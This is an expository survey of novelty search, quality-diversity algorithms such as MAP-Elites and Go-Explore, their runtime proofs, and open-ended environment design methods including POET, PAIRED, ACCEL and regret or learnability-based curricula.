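Some later researchers have tried to avoid designing the behaviour space by hand. In *Discovering and Exploiting Sparse Rewards in a Learned Behavior Space* (2021), the system learns the space instead. The problem mostly remains, because the learned features still have to track differences that matter for the task.

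### When too much is new

Suppose a descriptor has six features and each can take nine values. That makes $9^6 = 531{,}441$ distinct behaviours, more than twice the 250,000 trials that a maze run allowed. A seventh feature raises the number to 4,782,969.

Whether such numbers make novelty search unworkable depends on how it moves through the space. In a theoretical paper, *Novelty search*, Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx argue that in the long run it behaves like uniform random sampling of behaviours. This is useful because we can't sample behaviours directly, since nobody knows which network will take a robot to a given spot. Selecting networks at random achieves little, as the hard maze shows.

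The number of uniform samples needed still grows quickly as features are added. If only one of the 531,441 behaviours solves the problem, 250,000 uniform samples will include it a little more than a third of the time. With the seventh feature, the chance drops to about 5%. If the objective wasn't deceptive, it might have guided a convergent search through such a space, but novelty search gets no such guidance.

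In practice, novelty search may never run long enough to sample behaviours uniformly. Under uniform sampling, the three useless points in Kistemaker and Whiteson's grid would have made no difference, because the first point would still have been in the right corner once in every 10,000 samples. Two million trials would then have been more than enough, yet 29 of 70 runs failed. Those runs must have been far from uniform coverage, presumably because they kept trying new arrangements of the useless points.

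Wiegand's *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge* describes how, in simplified versions of the algorithm, the archive spreads out to cover the space while staying packed as efficiently as possible. It converges to an ε-net, a set of points such that everything in the space lies within a distance ε of at least one of them. On this reading, too, the amount of searching required depends on the size of the space, since a larger space needs more points to cover it at the same spacing.

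The archive also has to be large enough, because a poorly chosen limit on its size can make the search cycle back to behaviours it has already explored (*BR-NS*, 2021). In the hard maze, however, Lehman and Stanley kept only the latest 250 entries, and the search still succeeded in all 40 runs with about the same amount of computation.

Novelty search was less successful when two outer walls were removed from that maze. The walls had limited where a robot could end up. Without them, it could wander off into empty space and stop somewhere new every time without learning anything about corridors. Novelty search succeeded in 5 of 100 runs and objective-based search in 2, a difference that could easily be chance.

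Other researchers found the same limit. *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) cites Cuccu and Gomez, among others, as finding that novelty search can perform poorly when the behaviour space is vast or includes features unrelated to the task. In 2011, Cuccu and Gomez tried a problem with many more possible solutions than the mazes and found no advantage in selecting for novelty alone. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) warns that too detailed a descriptor can draw the search into regions irrelevant to the task. These results restrict the weak claim. Keeping what is different helps with a deceptive objective only if the differences are few enough, or relevant enough, for the search to get through them.

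Lehman and Stanley's own remedy is minimal criteria novelty search. As Kistemaker and Whiteson describe it, a candidate that fails to meet a minimal standard of performance gets a novelty score of zero, however unusual it is. In the maze without outer walls, for example, the standard could require the robot to stop inside the original boundary. Lehman and Stanley compare this to nature, where organisms can live in very different ways as long as they reproduce.

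The variant shrinks the search space but needs even more prior knowledge. The standard must be strict enough to narrow the search, but if it is too strict it may exclude the stepping stones. Until a candidate meets the standard, all candidates score zero and the search has no basis for choosing among them.

A different remedy is to reward both novelty and performance on the objective. Mouret (2011) takes this approach in *Novelty-Based Multiobjectivization*, considering it too radical in many contexts to abandon the objective. Lehman and Stanley accept that novelty search does not tend to improve a solution once it has found one. They report that in Mouret's earlier maze experiments, novelty alone reached the goal fastest, while combining it with the objective produced robots that stopped closer to the goal.

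## Archives that keep many different good solutions

When a search rewards novelty and performance together, all candidates still compete with each other, which is a problem when different kinds of solution have different limits. In 2011 Lehman and Stanley compared this to judging bacteria, butterflies, badgers and bears on a single measure such as speed. The slow kinds lose, so the search never reveals how fast a butterfly can get. Quality diversity avoids this by making each candidate compete only with candidates that behave like it.

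Lehman and Stanley's novelty search with local competition gives each candidate one score for novelty and another for how it performs against its 15 nearest neighbours in the behaviour space. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, replaced the neighbours with a fixed grid. Their algorithm, MAP-Elites, is simpler to run and understand, and much of the later work builds on it.

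### Filling a map cell by cell

The user chooses a score and a few features. In Mouret and Clune's example, the score is a robot's speed and the features are its height, its weight and the energy it uses per metre. Cutting each feature into ranges divides the behaviour space into cells, one of which might hold tall, light, efficient robots. Each cell stores a single solution, the best of its kind so far, called its *elite*. The algorithm then works like this:

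1. Generate some random solutions and put each one in its cell, keeping the better one if two land in the same cell.
2. Pick a filled cell at random and make a changed copy of its elite.
3. Run the copy, and record its score and its behaviour descriptor.
4. Put the copy in the cell that matches its descriptor if that cell is empty or if the copy beats the elite there. Otherwise discard it.
5. Go back to step 2.

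In the nine-position example, each position has its own cell, and a change moves a solution one step left or right. The archive starts with position 3. Eventually the algorithm steps to position 4, which scores 5, and then to position 5, which scores only 2. The hill climber rejected that second move because it compared the two positions. MAP-Elites compares position 5 only with the occupant of cell 5, and that cell is empty, so position 5 stays. It is as likely as position 4 to be the next parent, because step 2 ignores scores. Positions 6 and 7 enter the archive in the same way, and from position 7 the search reaches the summit at position 8.

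With nine cells for nine positions, no two candidates compete, so the search again just visits every position. Real problems have far more solutions than cells. Suppose the line has only three cells, for positions 0 to 2, 3 to 5 and 6 to 8. Position 5 now shares a cell with position 4, which scores higher, so the archive keeps only position 4. The archive ends up with positions 2 and 4, and MAP-Elites gets stuck where the hill climber did because no single step from either position reaches the third cell.

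Finer cells protect more stepping stones, but there are more of them to fill, and the number multiplies with every added feature. *Vector Quantized-Elites* (2025) describes dividing up the behaviour space as the main difficulty of MAP-Elites, because the right division depends so heavily on the problem. In *Dominated Novelty Search*, Bahlous-Boldi, Janmohamed and colleagues (2025) say that a grid works badly when the reachable behaviours form an awkward shape, have gaps, extend without limit or need many features to describe. Much the same conditions cause trouble for novelty search, which also relies on a behaviour descriptor.

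### Measuring an archive

Researchers usually judge an archive by more than its best solution. *Coverage* is the number of filled cells, or the share of the fillable ones. The *QD-score* adds up the scores of all the elites:

$$\text{QD-score}=\sum_{c\,\in\,\text{filled cells}} f(x_c)$$

where $x_c$ is the elite in cell $c$ and $f$ is the objective. On the line, a full nine-cell archive has a coverage of 9 and a QD-score of 31. The stuck archive with three cells has a coverage of 2 and a QD-score of 8.

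A high QD-score doesn't guarantee a good best solution. An archive that holds positions 0 to 7 scores 21 but lacks the summit, while one that holds only positions 4, 7 and 8 scores 18 and includes it. Someone who wants a repertoire may prefer the first archive, but the weak claim is about reaching an objective, so it depends on the best solution.

Coverage also depends on the rules of the archive. *Quality-Diversity Search in Sound Generation* (2026) describes a system that evolves sounds and scores them by a classifier's confidence that they belong to each of many classes. By default, one sound can occupy every cell that is empty or whose occupant it outscores, so the first sound fills the whole map, and full coverage needn't mean variety. When the researchers let each sound compete only for the cell of its most confident class, coverage reached 57.4%, although the QD-score followed a similar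 course.

### When one kind becomes the ancestor of another

In such an archive, the best solution of one kind may descend from a solution of a very different kind. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015) called this *goal switching* in *Innovation Engines*. They combined MAP-Elites with a neural network trained to recognise pictures. Each category the network recognises is a cell in the archive, and a picture's score in that cell is the network's confidence that the picture belongs to the category. A picture bred in one category can therefore replace the best picture in another if it scores higher there. The system is a little like Picbreeder, except that a classifier replaces the visitors and the list of categories is fixed.

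The best test of whether goal switching is useful is to compare a search that allows it with one that doesn't. Mouret and Clune report that Nguyen and colleagues ran such a test and found better solutions in each cell with MAP-Elites than with a separate search for that cell. This comparison is more informative than a count of switches, because a lineage can cross many cells just by drifting, as long as its descendants keep landing in empty ones.

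Mouret and Clune traced ancestries in a task of their own. A small neural network receives patterns from an eight-pixel retina and must detect whether both the left and right halves contain an object. Its score is the percentage of all 256 patterns that it classifies correctly. The map has 512 by 512 cells and arranges networks by connection cost and modularity.

Most of the elites they sampled had a parent nearby on the map, and none had a parent more than halfway across it. But many of the high-scoring elites had a parent at a medium distance rather than in a neighboring cell. They also traced four randomly chosen elites back to the start, and those lineages often passed through many different regions. Four lineages are too few to tell how often this happens, and drift could account for some of the movement.

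The same experiment bears on the weak claim. Mouret and Clune gave equal numbers of evaluations to MAP-Elites, novelty search with local competition, random sampling and an ordinary evolutionary algorithm that selected only for correct answers. Over 20 runs of each, MAP-Elites did significantly better than the other three on coverage, the quality of its elites and the performance of its single best network. Its best networks therefore gave more correct answers than those from the algorithm that selected only for correct answers. Mouret and Clune attributed this to the task being deceptive.

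Mouret and Clune released the paper as an early draft and warned that the data might change. The ordinary algorithm had no way to keep its population varied, unlike the objective-based search in Lehman and Stanley's mazes, so it was easier to beat. Random sampling also covered more of the map than novelty search with local competition. Mouret and Clune could not explain this result, which is a reason to be cautious about broader conclusions.

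### Robots that recover and a search that returns

An archive can also be useful after the search is over. Cully and colleagues (2015), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, used MAP-Elites to prepare a six-legged robot for injury. The score was walking speed in simulation, and the descriptor was the share of time each leg spent on the ground. The resulting map held about 13,000 gaits. When the researchers damaged the real robot, it tried the gait that the map rated highest, measured how fast it walked, adjusted the predicted speeds of similar gaits, and tried the most promising one left. It usually found a working gait in under two minutes, without diagnosing the fault.

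Keeping many kinds of solution helps when the problem may change later, even if the original objective isn't deceptive. This benefit differs from the one in the weak claim. The healthy robot's best gait wasn't necessarily hard to find, but it was no longer the best once a leg had broken. A gait that hardly used that leg became valuable, though a convergent search would have discarded it as slow.

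Go-Explore, which Ecoffet and colleagues described in *First return, then explore* (2021), applies the idea to video games where points are rare. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to climb ladders, dodge a skull and fetch a key before scoring anything, and a learner that acts at random almost never gets that far. Go-Explore shrinks each game screen to a coarse grey image and treats screens whose shrunken images look alike as one cell. It stores a way of getting back to each cell. It picks a cell, returns to it without exploring on the way, takes random actions from there, and stores any new cells it reaches. It also replaces a stored route when it finds a shorter or higher-scoring one. Afterwards, a neural network learns to reproduce the best routes under less predictable conditions. The trained networks averaged more than 43,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge, almost four times the previous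 best.

That score alone doesn't show what the archive contributed, because Go-Explore also had a convenient definition of a cell and could restore a saved game. Two comparisons help separate these factors. On a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a shelf, Ecoffet and colleagues ran a learner that used the same cells as Go-Explore and received a bonus for reaching rarely visited ones. It found no reward, so the cells alone weren't enough. In another version of Go-Explore, a trained network had to play its way back to a stored state instead of restoring a saved game, and exploration still worked. Neither comparison removes only the archive, since the bonus learner also had to train a network while it explored. A tighter test would keep Go-Explore's cells and random actions but start every attempt from the beginning of the game.

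Later researchers have built archives of many other things. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, used one to look for situations in which TiZero, a trained football-playing program, plays badly. He sorted situations by which of 160 areas of the pitch the ball was in, and for each area kept the one with the highest regret, meaning the one in which TiZero fell furthest short of a reference player. He also filled an archive with prompts that draw undesirable answers from language models, and developers used the method to test and improve the safety of Meta's Llama 3 models. *DéjàQ* (2026) evolves questions for a language model to train on, and *DEI* (2026) evolves programs that fight one another in a simulated computer memory. In most of these cases the user wants the collection itself, so their success is weak evidence about whether diversity helps to reach one hard target.

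### What the proofs establish

Experiments with archives don't show how much of a result depends on the particular task. A few researchers have tried to answer this mathematically, by calculating how many evaluations a search needs on average to reach a solution of a given quality. In *Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms*, Bossek and Sudholt (2023) studied MAP-Elites on strings of $n$ bits, with the number of ones as the descriptor and one cell for each number from 0 to $n$. The nine-position line is an example of this setup if the number of ones in an eight-bit string determines the position.

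Suppose each bit flips with probability $1/n$ and the lowest filled cell holds a string with $i$ ones. To fill the next cell down, the search has to pick that string, which has a probability of at least $1/(n+1)$, and then flip exactly one of its ones, which has a probability of at least $i/(en)$, where $e$ is about 2.718. The average wait is therefore at most $en(n+1)/i$ evaluations. Adding up the waits gives

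$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{en(n+1)}{i}=O(n^2\log n),$$

which means that the total grows no faster than $n^2\log n$, apart from a constant factor. The same reasoning applies going up. For 100 bits, the two sums come to less than 285,000 evaluations, while the number of possible strings has 31 digits.

This argument holds for any scores, because an empty cell accepts any solution. If the score depends only on the number of ones, MAP-Elites finds the best string within this bound, however deceptive the scores are.

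The proof depends on the choice of descriptor, though. Bossek and Sudholt point out that swapping the meaning of zero and one in some of the bits would invalidate it. Wider cells can also slow the search. When each cell covers $k$ different numbers of ones, the time needed to fill the map can grow exponentially with $k$. On the easiest problem, where the score is the number of ones, MAP-Elites needs on the order of $n^2\log n$ evaluations, whereas a search with a single cell needs only about $n\log n$. With an archive of $n+1$ cells, MAP-Elites spends most of its evaluations on parents that aren't the best so far, which is wasteful when improving the score leads directly to the optimum.

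In *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization*, Qian, Xue and Wang (2024) compare MAP-Elites with an objective-only algorithm that has a population as large as the MAP-Elites archive and the same random starts and mutations. In MAP-Elites, a new solution competes only with the occupant of its cell, while in the objective-only algorithm it replaces the worst member of the whole population if it scores higher. This comparison isolates the effect of the survival rule more cleanly than most experiments do.

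One of their examples is easier to follow with small numbers. Take 11 red points and 19 blue points, with a line from every red point to every blue one, which makes 209 lines. The task is to choose at most 11 points that touch as many lines as possible. Choosing all the red points touches all 209. Choosing 11 blue points touches only 121 but is a local optimum, because swapping one or two of them for red points lowers the count to 119. Swapping three brings it back to 121, and it takes four swaps to do better. A search that has filled up with all-blue choices has to make all four swaps in one mutation.

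MAP-Elites can take another route when its descriptor is the number of chosen points. It keeps the empty choice, which touches no lines, because no other solution can occupy that cell. From there, the best single point is a red one, which touches 19 lines, the best pair is two red points, which touch 38, and so on up to 11 points. The empty choice is a good example of a stepping stone because it looks about as unpromising as a solution can.

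This problem belongs to a wider class in which adding an item never lowers the value, but raises it less the more items are already there. Qian and colleagues prove that on this class MAP-Elites reaches at least $1-1/e$ (about 63%) of the best possible value in expected time $O(n^2(\log n+k))$, where $k$ is now the number of items it may choose. On their example, the objective-only algorithm needs exponential expected time to do better than roughly half the best value. They prove a similar gap for set cover, where the task is to cover every element with the collection of sets that has the lowest total weight.

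These averages don't show how a typical run turns out. In the proof, the objective-only algorithm fails when one of its random starting solutions is the trap, all the others break the size limit, and copies of the trap then take over the population. The probability of this shrinks exponentially as the problem grows, but the wait that follows grows even faster, so the average is enormous. If most runs escape the trap, restarting the stuck ones would remove much of the disadvantage.

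Bossek and Sudholt cite a result that does concern typical runs. On certain problems where changing a 0 to a 1 always improves the score, provided no 1 changes to a 0, a search that keeps a single solution and uses a high mutation rate takes exponential time with high probability. MAP-Elites needs only $O(n^2\log n)$. But the single-solution search can also solve these problems in about $n\log n$ evaluations by flipping one bit at a time, so an archive is hardly necessary.

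Both sets of proofs also show MAP-Elites following the same steps as a greedy algorithm, which builds up a solution by always adding the most useful item. An existing multi-objective algorithm that treats the number of chosen items as a second goal has matching guarantees. The proofs therefore support a qualified form of the weak claim, that keeping weaker solutions can provably help a search escape a local optimum if someone has chosen a descriptor that preserves the solutions along the way out. They don't show that quality diversity is the only way to do this, or the most efficient.

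### Whole solutions or reusable parts

Each cell in these archives holds a complete solution, and some researchers think this limits what the search can discover. *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* argues that novelty search and quality diversity recall whole solutions rather than taking them apart and recombining the pieces. A robot can reuse a stored gait in similar circumstances, but the archive doesn't separate the gait into parts, such as a way of checking balance or a way of judging distance, that might also be useful for climbing or carrying.

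The proposed framework stores a small set of basic operations, $P$, and a set of rules for combining them, $C$. The closure $\mathcal{L}(P,C)$ is everything the rules can build from the operations in any number of steps. A reusable combination is like castling in chess, a pattern that recurs across games that otherwise differ. On this account, a stepping stone is a new operation or a new pattern of combination, and a discovery is interesting if it enlarges the closure. A few parts could then generate an unlimited number of solutions, whereas an archive of complete solutions holds at most one per cell.

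The criticism applies fairly well to Cully's robot, because after an injury it chooses from gaits it already has, but less well to the search that produced those gaits. MAP-Elites alters its elites and can cross two of them, and a descendant in a distant cell may keep only some of its ancestor's structure, though the algorithm doesn't record which parts it reuses.

An archive of whole solutions can also reveal what its members have in common. In *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) argued that elites with very different behaviour are likely to lie close together in the search space, because high-performing solutions share many features. Gaier (2020) trained a neural network on the elites from MAP-Elites to capture their common recipe, then searched among the solutions that the recipe could produce. This worked on problems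 with 1,000 interacting dimensions, and other algorithms could reuse the recipe. The recipe is reusable knowledge drawn from whole solutions, although it lacks the separate operations and rules for combining them that the compositional framework requires.

How much an archive loses by storing only whole solutions probably depends on how those solutions are built. In the evolved Picbreeder Skull, a single connection could open the mouth, so an archive that stored the Skull would also store a mouth that later searches could use. If the archive instead stored the copy trained by gradient descent, it would have the same picture, but a later search couldn't easily use any part of it.

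## Systems that invent problems as well as solutions

An archive of whole solutions or parts stops growing once there is nothing new left to find in the task. On the nine-position line, a search that has stored all nine positions can only revisit them. Novelty search lasts longer in a walled maze, but it too runs out once robots have stopped in every part of the floor. A person then has to choose the next task, because a learning algorithm gains nothing from running longer on one it has already solved, as Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020) point out in *Enhanced POET*.

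A system that trains against an improving opponent keeps learning for longer, but the contest stays the same. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* argues that no amount of practice at Go, or at pushing a rival off a pedestal, will produce a system that can write poetry and invent mathematics.

In 2017 Brant and Stanley let mazes evolve alongside the neural networks that solved them. A maze could reproduce if at least one network solved it, and a network could reproduce if it solved at least one maze. The mazes grew more complex, but the method deleted any maze that no current network could solve, even if a little training would have been enough. POET, introduced two years later, keeps such problems and trains agents on them.

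### Terrains that grow with their walkers

POET's problems are obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker. A small neural network reads 24 sensor values and moves the walker's hips and knees. A few numbers, such as stump height, gap width and ground roughness, describe each terrain. The walker earns points for moving forward, loses a few for tilting and effort, and loses 100 if it falls. It solves a terrain by reaching the far end with at least 230 points.

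The algorithm starts with flat ground and an untrained walker, then repeats these steps, some of them only at intervals:

1. Pick terrains whose own walker scores at least 200, and make up to 512 altered copies of them. One change might raise the stumps by 0.2 or widen the gaps by 0.4.
2. Try an existing walker on each copy. Discard the copy if the walker scores below 50, which suggests the terrain is too hard, or above 300, which suggests it is too easy. From the rest, admit those that differ most from present and past terrains. If there are now too many, retire the oldest.
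3. Train every walker on its own terrain. The training method, evolution strategies, tests 512 slightly altered versions of the network and shifts its connection strengths toward the versions that scored well.
4. Try each walker on the other terrains. If a visitor beats the terrain's own walker, a copy of the visitor takes its place.

The last step can carry a skill learned on a harder problem back to an easier one. In one run, a walker on flat ground learned to shuffle forward in a crouch. At iteration 400, a copy of it moved to new terrain with small stumps, where it kept stumbling until it learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, the upright walker moved back to the flat terrain and replaced the crouching one. After 3,000 iterations, the crouching gait scored 309 and the upright one 349.

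To test whether the detours were necessary, POET's designers tried other ways of solving terrains that POET had created and solved. In one control, they trained new walkers directly on five such terrains, with five attempts at each. The best scores ranged from 13.6 to 39.6, far below 230. The walkers had reached a typical local optimum, learning to stop in front of the first dangerous obstacle because standing still avoids the penalty for falling.

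A second control used a curriculum. The walker began on flat ground, and each time it scored 200, some of the obstacles moved one step closer to the target terrain. It had as many training steps as POET had used on the target's line of ancestors. The curriculum often reached the easiest class of targets but failed on the two harder classes. The hardest class, "extremely challenging", combined stumps up to at least 2.4, gaps up to at least 6.0 and roughness of at least 4.5. In the standard difficult version of this course, these values are 2.0, 3.0 and 1.0.

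Both controls favour POET because the targets are terrains it had already solved. The Picbreeder reruns had the same imbalance. The designers acknowledge that POET can't guarantee reaching a particular target. The budget also favours POET because it excludes the side branches that led nowhere but might have supplied a useful walker. A curriculum that moves in a straight line toward the target is only one of many a teacher could devise.

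A third control avoids most of these problems. The designers ran POET three more times with transfer switched off, so both versions invented their own terrains. Without transfer, POET solved no extremely challenging terrains, and the terrains it solved covered much less of the possible range. This is good evidence that walkers trained on one problem help with others, and it supports the weak claim better than the comparisons with chosen targets do.

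### Counting new problems

The first version of POET used a few numbers to describe the few kinds of obstacle a terrain could contain, and used the same numbers to measure how new the terrain was. Wang and colleagues changed both methods in 2020. In their version, a small neural network generates the terrain by taking a horizontal position and returning the height of the ground there. NEAT evolves this network, as it did the networks that produced Picbreeder's pictures.

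The new measure of novelty compares terrains by how the walkers rank on them, regardless of the shape of the ground. Suppose three walkers, A, B and C, finish in that order on flat ground. Turning the ranks into evenly spaced numbers from 0.5 to −0.5 gives (0.5, 0, −0.5). If a slightly rougher terrain lowers all their scores but leaves the order unchanged, its distance from flat ground is zero. If stumps reverse the order, perhaps because C walks with one leg raised, the numbers become (−0.5, 0, 0.5) and the distance is $\sqrt{1+0+1}\approx 1.41$. POET therefore gets a descriptor without anyone listing which features of a terrain matter, which was the hard part of using novelty search. A designer still sets the limits beyond which a very high or very low score no longer counts.

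Wang and colleagues also proposed a way to measure whether such a system keeps inventing, the *accumulated number of novel environments created and solved*, or ANNECS. It counts each terrain that was neither too easy nor too hard when judged against all the walkers the run had produced so far, and that some walker later solved.

The count for the original POET levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. The enhanced version was still climbing at the end of its 60,000 iterations, though a little more slowly after 30,000. Wang and colleagues attribute the slowdown to harder terrains, which take longer to solve and must be solved before they can be used to generate new ones. They attribute the original's plateau to its terrain description, which ran out of new kinds of obstacle.

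The comparison doesn't prove that explanation, because the algorithm and the terrain description changed at the same time. But in a separate test that kept the original terrain description, the new measure of novelty produced no more variety or difficulty than the old one and took 82% more computation. The wider range of terrains is therefore the more likely cause of the longer run.

Wang and colleagues also repeated the controls on 15 terrains taken from early, middle and late in five runs. This time they tried two training methods, and a curriculum that raised the ground from flat to its full height in steps of 2%. The controls could solve the early terrains but did significantly worse than POET on the middle and late ones. As before, the terrains were ones POET had already solved.

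### Choosing tasks by regret

POET's limits of 50 and 300 suit this walker, and another task would need different ones. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) proposed a score that works for any task with a numerical reward. A designer leaves some features of the environment open, such as the position of the walls in a maze. A teacher program sets them, and a student program trains on the result. Each setting of these features is called a *level*.

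A teacher that chooses levels at random seldom builds anything as structured as a maze. One that tries to make the student score as low as possible can simply wall off the goal. Dennis and colleagues therefore reward the teacher for the student's *regret*, the gap between the best possible score on a level and the student's score:

$$\text{Regret}^{\theta}(\pi)=U^{\theta}(\pi^{*})-U^{\theta}(\pi)$$

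Here $\theta$ is the level, $\pi$ is the student's policy (its rule for choosing actions), $\pi^{*}$ is the best policy for that level, and $U$ is the total reward. Suppose a maze pays up to 1 point for reaching the goal, and less if the route takes longer:

| Maze | Best possible score | Student's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No route to the goal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Already mastered | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
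| Short, but the student gets lost | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Long, and the student gets lost | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

An impossible maze produces no regret, because even the best policy fails on it. The highest regret comes from the easiest maze that the student can't yet solve. Once the student has learned to solve it, the regret drops and the teacher has to find something harder.

The best possible score is usually impossible to compute. PAIRED, a method Dennis and colleagues built, therefore trains a second student and uses the difference between the two students' scores to estimate how far the first falls short of the best. If neither student can solve a maze, the estimate is zero even when a route exists. In tests on two difficult human-designed mazes, PAIRED's students reached the goal in 40% and 18% of trials. Students whose teacher minimised their score reached it in 10% and 0% of trials, and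 students trained on random levels never reached it.

PAIRED's teacher has to learn to build levels from nothing, which makes it hard to train. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) replaced this teacher with evolution. Its method, ACCEL, stores levels with high estimated regret, makes small edits to them, such as adding or removing a wall, and keeps an edited level if its regret is also high. Starting from empty rooms, ACCEL produced mazes with more walls and longer solutions than other methods. Its students solved nearly all of a set of unseen test mazes, while the next best method stayed below 80%. On the walker's obstacle courses, ACCEL reached terrains about as complex as POET's with less than 0.05% of the experience. But ACCEL trains a single walker to handle all the terrains, whereas POET trains a specialist for each,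 and Parker-Holder and colleagues didn't run the two methods side by side.

Like a convergent search, ACCEL keeps only levels that score well, in this case on regret. It doesn't reward novelty, but the scores change as the student learns, so the levels keep changing. A system can therefore keep producing new tasks without divergent search. Some later methods combine novelty with regret. *TRACED* (2025) describes one called CENIE, which adds a level's novelty and regret into a single priority score.

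The estimates of regret turned out to be poor. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) compared the usual estimates with how often a robot succeeded on 2,500 levels of a navigation task. The estimates often gave high scores to levels the robot had already mastered, so much of its training taught it little. The paper proposed a simpler score, *learnability*, which is $p(1-p)$ for a level the robot solves with probability $p$. This is 0.25 when the robot succeeds half the time, 0.09 when it succeeds nine times in ten, and zero when it always succeeds or always fails.

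The method tests the student on thousands of random levels and trains it partly on the most learnable ones. It beat ACCEL and random selection in all four settings tested. Selecting levels by regret also worked well where regret could be computed exactly, so the fault lay in the estimates of regret. Learnability also has a weakness, since it doesn't distinguish an impossible level from a solvable one that the student always fails.

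In 2026, researchers were still working on how to pick levels. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses learnability, while *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) proposes a better estimate of regret and reports that it improves every regret-based method tested.

Learning can stall even when regret is measured exactly. Suppose a level's exit lies behind one of two identical doors. The best policy for that level goes straight to the right door, but a student that can't tell which door is right will sometimes choose wrongly, however long it trains. Some regret always remains, and the teacher may keep returning to the level because no other has more. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) showed that learning does stall in this way while the student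 could still learn from other levels, and that learning continues under a modified method.

### Agents that set their own goals

An agent can also set itself new tasks in a world that stays the same. Researchers call such an agent *autotelic*. Colas and colleagues explain in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* that the agent needs a compact way to represent goals and a way to tell whether it has achieved one.

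Cvjetko, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *The Artificial Experimentalist*, built an autotelic agent called CARL for Lenia, a relative of Conway's Game of Life. Lenia is a grid of cells, each with an activity between 0 and 1. At every step, each cell takes a weighted sum $u$ of the activity around it and changes in proportion to

$$\varphi(u)=2\exp\left(-\frac{(u-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)-1 .$$

The cell grows if the sum is close to a preferred value $\mu$ and decays if it is far away, and $\sigma$ sets how close it has to be. Some rules produce *solitons*, compact patterns that hold together and often glide across the grid. Cvjetko and colleagues show that a patch of random activity can turn the best-known soliton, dissolve it, make it spread over the whole grid or change it into a different stable pattern.

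At the start of each episode, CARL draws a goal made up of a target for the total activity, a price for each intervention and one of 85 Lenia rules. At each step it can raise or lower the activity in a small disc, or do nothing. Its reward is

$$r=-\sqrt{\frac{|M-\tau|}{N}}-c\cdot[\text{CARL intervened}]$$

where $M$ is the total activity, $\tau$ is the target, $N$ is the number of cells, $c$ is the price, and the bracket is 1 if CARL intervened and 0 if it didn't. On the grid of 64 by 64 cells, missing the target by 41 units costs about 0.1 per step, as much as one intervention at a price of 0.1. The formula doesn't mention solitons, but a pattern that holds the right amount of activity by itself saves CARL the cost of intervening.

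To test the results, Cvjetko and colleagues let the grid run for 5,000 steps without intervention. They counted a soliton if the remaining activity was above zero but below 10% of the grid's capacity. CARL made solitons more often, and under more of the rules, than four baselines. These were doing nothing, acting at random, and two versions of a simple procedure that adds activity when there is too little and removes it when there is too much. Like CARL, the last two had access to the total activity, but they could not learn where to intervene. For high targets, CARL sometimes made several separate solitons that added up to the right total. It also found solitons under rules that were not used in its training.

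A second agent learned to steer 24 solitons that the first had discovered. The researchers scored it by the cosine of the angle between the intended and actual directions, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a right angle. It averaged 0.91, and did equally well on 24 solitons it had not seen. In new directions, it averaged 0.81 with familiar solitons and 0.76 with unfamiliar ones. The new task used the first agent's discoveries, although a person chose it.

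These experiments don't show that setting many goals is better than setting one, because none of the baselines was an agent trained on a single goal. It is also unclear how much the price contributes. Varying it in tests of the trained agent made little difference to how often solitons appeared. The researchers suspect that varying it during training was crucial, but this is speculation.

CARL also sets its own goals only in a limited sense. It picks them at random from ranges set by its designers, and doesn't move on to more ambitious ones as it improves. Cvjetko and colleagues say that its reward, possible actions and observations reflect what a person already finds interesting about Lenia. In an earlier system, *Expedition & Expansion* (2025), a vision-language model supplied the goals. Novelty search explored a variant of Lenia through small changes, and at regular intervals the model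 described a pattern unlike those found so far, which became the search's next target. This produced more diverse patterns than three baselines. The targets were useful here as a way to reach distant parts of the space.

### When the space of tasks runs out

All these systems choose from tasks that someone made possible beforehand. The first POET's terrain description allowed roughly 120,000 combinations of stump and gap ranges, not counting roughness. It therefore probably plateaued long before trying every combination, once the remaining terrains were too similar to earlier ones or too hard to cross.

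The network that draws terrains for the enhanced version can in principle produce any landscape, but the walker keeps the same body and is still rewarded for moving from left to right. Wang and colleagues expect the algorithm's ANNECS count to level off eventually, once there are no new courses the walker could physically cross. They attribute this limit to the environment and consider the algorithm itself unlimited. They may be right, but only a run in a much richer environment could show it. A limited task space may also partly explain AdA's slowdown.

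Generated worlds are one way to get beyond a designer's list of obstacles. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, turns a written description into a scene that a person or an agent can move through for a few minutes, producing each frame in response to their actions. Such a model could supply far more varied surroundings than stumps and gaps. Rutherford and colleagues mention learned world models as a possible source of extra practice for methods like theirs.

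A generated world still needs a goal and a way to check whether the agent has reached it. Errors in the generated scene could make a possible goal impossible or reward a trick that works nowhere else. The model's training data also limits what it can generate, even if nobody can list those limits in advance. An ANNECS count that kept rising in generated worlds long after it had levelled off in hand-built ones would be good evidence that generated worlds make a difference.

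The ANNECS count checks only that a task was suitably difficult and that some agent eventually solved it, although *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-Ended Learning* (2022) describes it as a measure of interesting new content. A system could keep the count rising with endless variations on one obstacle course, as long as each needed a little more training. Regret and learnability don't measure whether a task is interesting either. OMNI, a later system, tries to do so by asking a language model.

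## Telling worthwhile novelty from noise

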